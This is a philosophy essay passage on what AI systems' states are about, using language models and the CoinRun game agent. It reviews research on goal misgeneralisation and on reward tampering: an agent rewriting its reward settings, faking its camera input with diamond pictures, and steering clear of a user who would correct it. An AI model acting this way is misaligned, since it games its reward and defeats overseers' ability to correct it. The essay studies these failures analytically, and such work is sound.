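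Rhee's theory of referential profiles is meant to supply one. A profile is the organised set of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections that people use to keep a conversation on one topic. The profile for "Paris" includes the Louvre, the Seine, and the difference between the French city and the one in Texas. Human speakers build profiles partly from perception and memory. Rhee argues that models can acquire derivative profiles from the traces that human talk leaves in text, and that these profiles are spread over many internal numbers and called up by context.

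This may well explain how a model keeps the boxer apart from the man with the credit score, but not why the profile for Peano is about Peano. If fitting a profile were enough, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Rhee accepts Kripke's view that the chain of use ties a name to its bearer, and wants profiles to explain how the model then uses the name.

In Strawson's distant region, everything here has a double, including Peano. People there have written exactly the same texts as people here, and engineers there train a model in exactly the same way as ours. The two models contain the same numbers, so every experiment on their insides gives the same result. We therefore couldn't use such an experiment to find out which Peano either model is about.

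If purpose alone determines what a state is about, the two models' states can't differ in what they are about, because the models use them in the same way and would succeed in the same circumstances. When a model has only learned to predict text, its success doesn't depend on any mathematician, so the natural conclusion is that its states are about words. A theorist could try to distinguish the models by counting their surroundings as part of their use, since ours answers people who ask about our Peano, but this works only because those people's use of the name traces back to him.

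Teleosemantic accounts can distinguish the models by their histories. Our model's raters checked its answers against records of our Peano, and the other model's raters used records of his double. Before this feedback, each model might have lacked any state with the function of tracking a man, even if it wrote the same sentence about him. On these accounts, further training could change what a model's state is about without changing its words.

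Representational accounts differ on whether they can determine which Peano a model's states are about. Structural matching can't, because both Peanos match equally well. A causal theory can, even for a model that has never had any feedback, because the text each model was trained on traces back to a different man. But the text also traces back to its writers, printers and typists, and the causal theorist still has to explain why a state inside the model is about Peano and not about the word "Peano".

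## A game-playing agent trained to fetch a coin

Unlike a language model, which gets the name "Peano" from people who already used it for a man, a program that learns to play a video game by trial and error gets no names from anyone. If anything in the program is about an object, that has to come from its own interactions with the game.

Researchers call such a program an agent, and it usually learns by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a picture of the game and makes a move, and the training process returns a number called the reward. Over millions of moves, training adjusts the agent so that moves leading to more reward become more likely. This ought to be a favourable case for a purpose-only account, because the designers have written down exactly what counts as success.

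### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 such levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

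This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. It would be a different kind of failure if the agent lost its skills and ran into the first monster.

The coin may have had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the tests.

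These results are old and come from small networks that each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. The results show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in the much larger agents of 2026.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment but scored it differently, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence that it was usually after the coin, because a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small advantage could easily have come from avoiding monsters. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

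### The coin, the end of the level and the reward

In every training level, the coin is at the end and is the only source of reward, so the agent touches the coin, reaches the end and receives a reward of 10 together or not at all. Its success in training therefore fits three candidates for what it is after, namely the coin, the end of the level and the reward. More success on the same levels would not favour any of them, but results on other levels could.

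| Situation | An agent after the coin | An agent after the end of the level | An agent after the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the coin is at the end and pays 10 | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| The coin is halfway along and pays 10 | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin |
| The coin is halfway along and pays nothing, but a switch near the start pays 10 | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the switch |

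Moving the coin makes *c* differ from *e*, and the agent's behaviour is then evidence that it is not pursuing the coin. But *r* still equals 10*c*, so if an agent did go to the coin, we could not tell whether it was pursuing the coin or the reward. To tell these apart, we would have to change what produces the reward, as in the imagined test with the switch.

That test makes sense only if the agent can find out what is rewarded, and the CoinRun agent can't. Its only input is the current picture of the game. The philosopher Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in this kind of training the reward arrives after the network has processed its input. The reward therefore changes the network's settings only for next time. Once training is over, we could disconnect the reward and the agent would make exactly the same moves. We could instead resume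 training with the switch, and the agent would probably learn to go there. But an agent that had been after the coin would probably learn this too, so we couldn't tell from the result what either agent had been after before.

Some agents do receive rewards as inputs. In Butlin's example, algorithm distillation, a network can connect past rewards with past observations and moves, and act differently as a result. We could run the switch test on such a network without changing its settings.

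*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It could observe its rewards but did not make good use of them. In training, it was accompanied by a second program that always took the right order, and it learned to follow that program. The researchers then substituted a program that took a wrong order, and the agent kept following even as its penalties mounted. This is evidence against both the reward and the correct order as what guided the agent, since it got neither. Like moving the coin, the test does not separate those two candidates from each other.

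### What the agent's moves leave open

"The end of the level" could mean that the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time.

However, only part of the agent favoured going right. One part of the network, the actor, chooses moves. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. On 950 images from various stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. In a typical level with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent went through the wall, but the actor carried on past it. The agent as a whole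 may therefore have had no single goal.

These experiments are good evidence about how the agent would move in situations it didn't meet in training, but they don't show that anything in it is about the right-hand end of the level. A ball on a slope will also roll to the bottom wherever we put a coin. Shah and colleagues base their definition of a goal on Dennett's intentional stance. It requires only that the agent's behaviour performs some task well, and they say the agent need not represent the goal or want to pursue it.

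Langosco and colleagues have a stricter test that would exclude the ball. It compares how likely a path would be under two explanations. In one, the thing that moved is an agent pursuing one of a list of goals. In the other, it is a device that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. They tried the test on artificial paths through a grid. The probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999 for a path leading to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to meet a memorised route.

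This puts numbers on Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals where doing so helps us predict. But the answer depends on which goals we consider and how likely we thought each one was beforehand. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful list of goals is hard to draw up. If "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same path, observing that path can't change their relative odds.

### Training that tells the goals apart

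Later work has mostly tried to make agents pursue the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues used ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in a different place, without receiving any reward, and compared what it found with the situations that had earned rewards in training. The method produced two hypotheses about what had earned those rewards: reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. A person could then choose the right hypothesis by looking at an image illustrating each one. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that gave equal weight to both hypotheses got it in 65.42%.

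The company presents this as success without new reward information, but the better result required a person to choose. We should expect this if the training levels fit both goals equally well. A system can discover that its past success is ambiguous, but it can't resolve the ambiguity by examining the same successes again. It needs further evidence or some built-in preference.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes choosing the training levels more carefully, using regret, which is the reward an agent could have earned on a level minus the reward it did earn. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is at the end of 999 levels out of 1,000 but somewhere else in the remaining one. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in that one level, earns 9.99 on average out of a possible 10, so training for a high average would do little to change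 it. But its regret on that level is 10, so training to minimise the largest regret has to improve how it plays there.

The paper shows mathematically that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted the problem better than training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal solution. These methods can help only if getting the coin and running to the end require different behaviour in some available level. If the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that simply runs to the end has no regret.

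*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose a target state and then evaluate it. An estimator can reject a bad proposal before the agent acts on it. Such an agent contains a representation of its goal, which we could examine separately from its moves. We would still need a theory of what makes the proposal about a coin rather than the place where coins usually are.

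### Diamonds and pictures of diamonds

An agent might pursue something in the world, such as the coin, or something in its own inputs, such as a high reward or a picture of a coin. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this difference mathematically, examining when an agent that maximises reward would gain from interfering with the process that produces the reward.

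In their main example, an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. If *D* and *K* are the numbers of diamonds and rocks there, the reward is

*r* = *aD* + *bK*,

where *a* and *b* are settings in the reward program. The designers intend *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. But the agent can change either setting by standing on a certain tile. If it makes both equal to 1 and brings in one diamond and two rocks, it receives 1 + 2 = 3. By the intended settings, the same result is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering.

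More generally, let *s* be the state of the world and *θ* the settings of the reward program. The agent receives *R*(*s*; *θ*), while the designers care about *R*(*s*; *θ*\*), where *θ*\* are the settings they intend. The agent can increase its reward either by changing *s*, for example by moving a diamond, or by changing *θ*. An agent whose goal is only a high reward has no reason to prefer changing *s*.

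One solution is to have the agent evaluate its plans using its present settings. If those are *θ*₁, it scores every future state by *R*(*s*; *θ*₁), even if the settings will have changed by then. Altering the settings no longer makes a plan look better, so the agent's goal concerns diamonds and rocks instead of a number it will receive. That goal may still be wrong, as in the example, where the program starts with faulty settings that reward rocks and a user corrects them if the agent passes by. One version of the agent foresees that new settings would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. Another version plans as if its present settings would always guide it, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent collects diamonds.

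The agent may also interfere with the information that the reward program receives. Suppose the program receives only an observation *o*, which depends on the state of the world and the camera's condition. The agent can cover the camera's view with pictures of diamonds, go to the goal area and collect a large reward. The reward program works as designed, but it receives the same *o* as it would if the diamonds were real.

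For this problem, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that remembers sticking a picture of a diamond on its camera need not believe that a diamond is there. But the solution works only if the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose, in their example, that two systems are both 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, but one records this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that reads the first correctly would take the second to be 90% confident in state 2. So the analysis explains how to give an agent a goal in the world if it already has beliefs about the world, but not what makes any of those beliefs a belief about diamonds.

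The analysis is also theoretical. In 2021 its authors thought that existing agents mostly could not tamper seriously, and the CoinRun agent certainly had no way to.

### What training gives an agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a history of reinforcement learning can give a system goals. He starts from a theory by Dretske. A bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck at them because a state of its visual system correlates with red pellets and comes to cause pecking. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is then an action, and the state represents red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, also meets Dretske's conditions even though it isn't pursuing anything. It learns to output "panda" because an internal pattern correlates with pandas.

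He thinks the difference is that reinforcement learning takes account of where each move leads. In one common method, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from move *a* in state *s*. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the best move there, and *γ* is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a jump earns nothing but puts the agent beside the coin, where its best move is worth 10. If *γ* is 0.9 and the jump's current estimate is 0, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the jump goes up, so the agent will tend to jump because of what jumping leads to. AlexNet can't learn this way, since its labels don't affect which photograph comes next.

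On Butlin's view, an agent's actions are the behaviors that learning selected for their contribution to reward, and the agent keeps its goals even if its designers stop training it. When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin that would have earned it reward, Langosco and colleagues say it succeeds at the wrong goal, but Butlin can say it fails by the standard set by its learning history. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the first concerns what the agent is now disposed to do and the second concerns why it came to do it.

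Butlin also holds that a network trained to copy the agent's moves exactly would not be an agent, because its training did not depend on where its moves led. No behavioural test could distinguish the two. But his account doesn't settle what either network's states are about. He says that the paper is not concerned with representations, and that by "goal" he does not mean a goal the agent has in mind.

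A teleosemantic theorist would also ask what the agent's tendency to run right was selected for. Training reinforced this tendency because there was a coin at the end, so the state behind it may represent a coin. But the network may have responded only to walls and open space, which raises the same indeterminacy problem as the frog. The coin is a weaker candidate than food was for the frog, because the agent behaves much the same when the coin is missing.

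Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics!* offers a more selective version of the theory. Demski holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and its territory match each other equally well, but on this view the map is about the territory, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory.

The post isn't about game-playing agents, but its idea applies differently to this agent's critic and actor. Training adjusts the critic so that its estimates fit the rewards that follow. The critic's output is therefore about future reward, and a high estimate beside a wall with no coin is wrong. Training adjusts the actor to bring about rewards, not to reflect anything. So on Demski's view, the actor's tendency to run right has no meaning of this kind, although other states that help produce that tendency might. The reward signal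 could not have steered the agent after training, but it is a good candidate for what one of the agent's states is about.

This leaves open whether the optimisation must have happened in the past. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that it need not have, and that Swampman could have meaningful thoughts because we could still best understand them as optimised to fit the world. Butlin denies that Swampman would immediately be an agent. They would presumably disagree in the same way about an exact copy of the trained network produced by chance through a computer fault.

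### Would another coin do?

Even an agent that learned to go for the coin wherever it lay would probably be pursuing coins in general. Each level has its own coin, and the agent gets the same reward for any of them. An agent may even accept a different kind of object as a replacement. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases in which the red line was in the way.

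The CoinRun agent also has no memory, because its network processes one picture at a time. If a coin went out of view and the program replaced it with a duplicate, the agent would receive the same pictures and make the same moves as if the original coin had come back. At most, a particular coin could guide the agent while it is in view, as a ship guides the torpedo.

Training could make it matter more which of two coins the agent gets. Suppose a level contains two identical coins. One flashes at the start, then both move around, and only the one that flashed gives a reward. An agent with a memory would get more reward if it kept track of that coin. This is Pylyshyn and Storm's task with a reward added. The goal is still general, since any coin that flashed would do, but the agent would need a connection with one particular coin to achieve it.

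A longer game could lead the agent to develop something closer to the ewe's ability. Suppose the agent keeps meeting the same few coins, and each behaves differently. One tends to roll into pits, and another to stay near monsters. The agent would do better if it could recognise each coin and keep a separate record of what it had learned about it. Its record of the first coin would then have the function of guiding its dealings with that coin. As with the lamb, the agent's past encounters would determine which coin the record was about.

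The designers can write a reward for one particular coin, but training can teach the agent to distinguish that coin only by differences that reach its inputs. Suppose the program rewards the agent only for coin 7, and sometimes secretly swaps that coin for a perfect duplicate. Let *s* be a state with coin 7 on a ledge, and *s′* the same state with the duplicate there instead. Then *R*(*s*) = 10 and *R*(*s′*) = 0. But the agent's current and past observations are the same in both cases, so it can't learn to take coin 7 and leave the duplicate.

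If an agent's goal is only to receive certain inputs, it can't be a goal about coin 7 in particular, because the duplicate would satisfy it equally well by supplying the same inputs. A goal about the world can be about a particular object, but it need not be, since any diamond satisfies the goal of getting a diamond into the goal area. The secret swap also doesn't show that the agent's states could not be about coin 7. If the agent had followed that coin through a long game and then took the duplicate for it, its records would still have come from coin 7, and it would be wrong about which coin it had, as the ewe can be wrong about which lamb is hers.

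It is a separate question whether a coin could matter to the agent, in the sense of being good for it. In a talk on conscious experience, Butlin discusses the related question of whether artificial systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. He proposes that such an experience picks out something, such as an action, a state or a stimulus, and motivates the system to repeat, pursue or approach it, or to avoid it. One objection is that only living things, which have to maintain themselves, have the interests that such experiences require. Butlin replies that animals also have these experiences about external events, including reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind them. If an agent could enjoy getting a coin, this would not require an attachment to one particular coin, because it could enjoy getting any of them.
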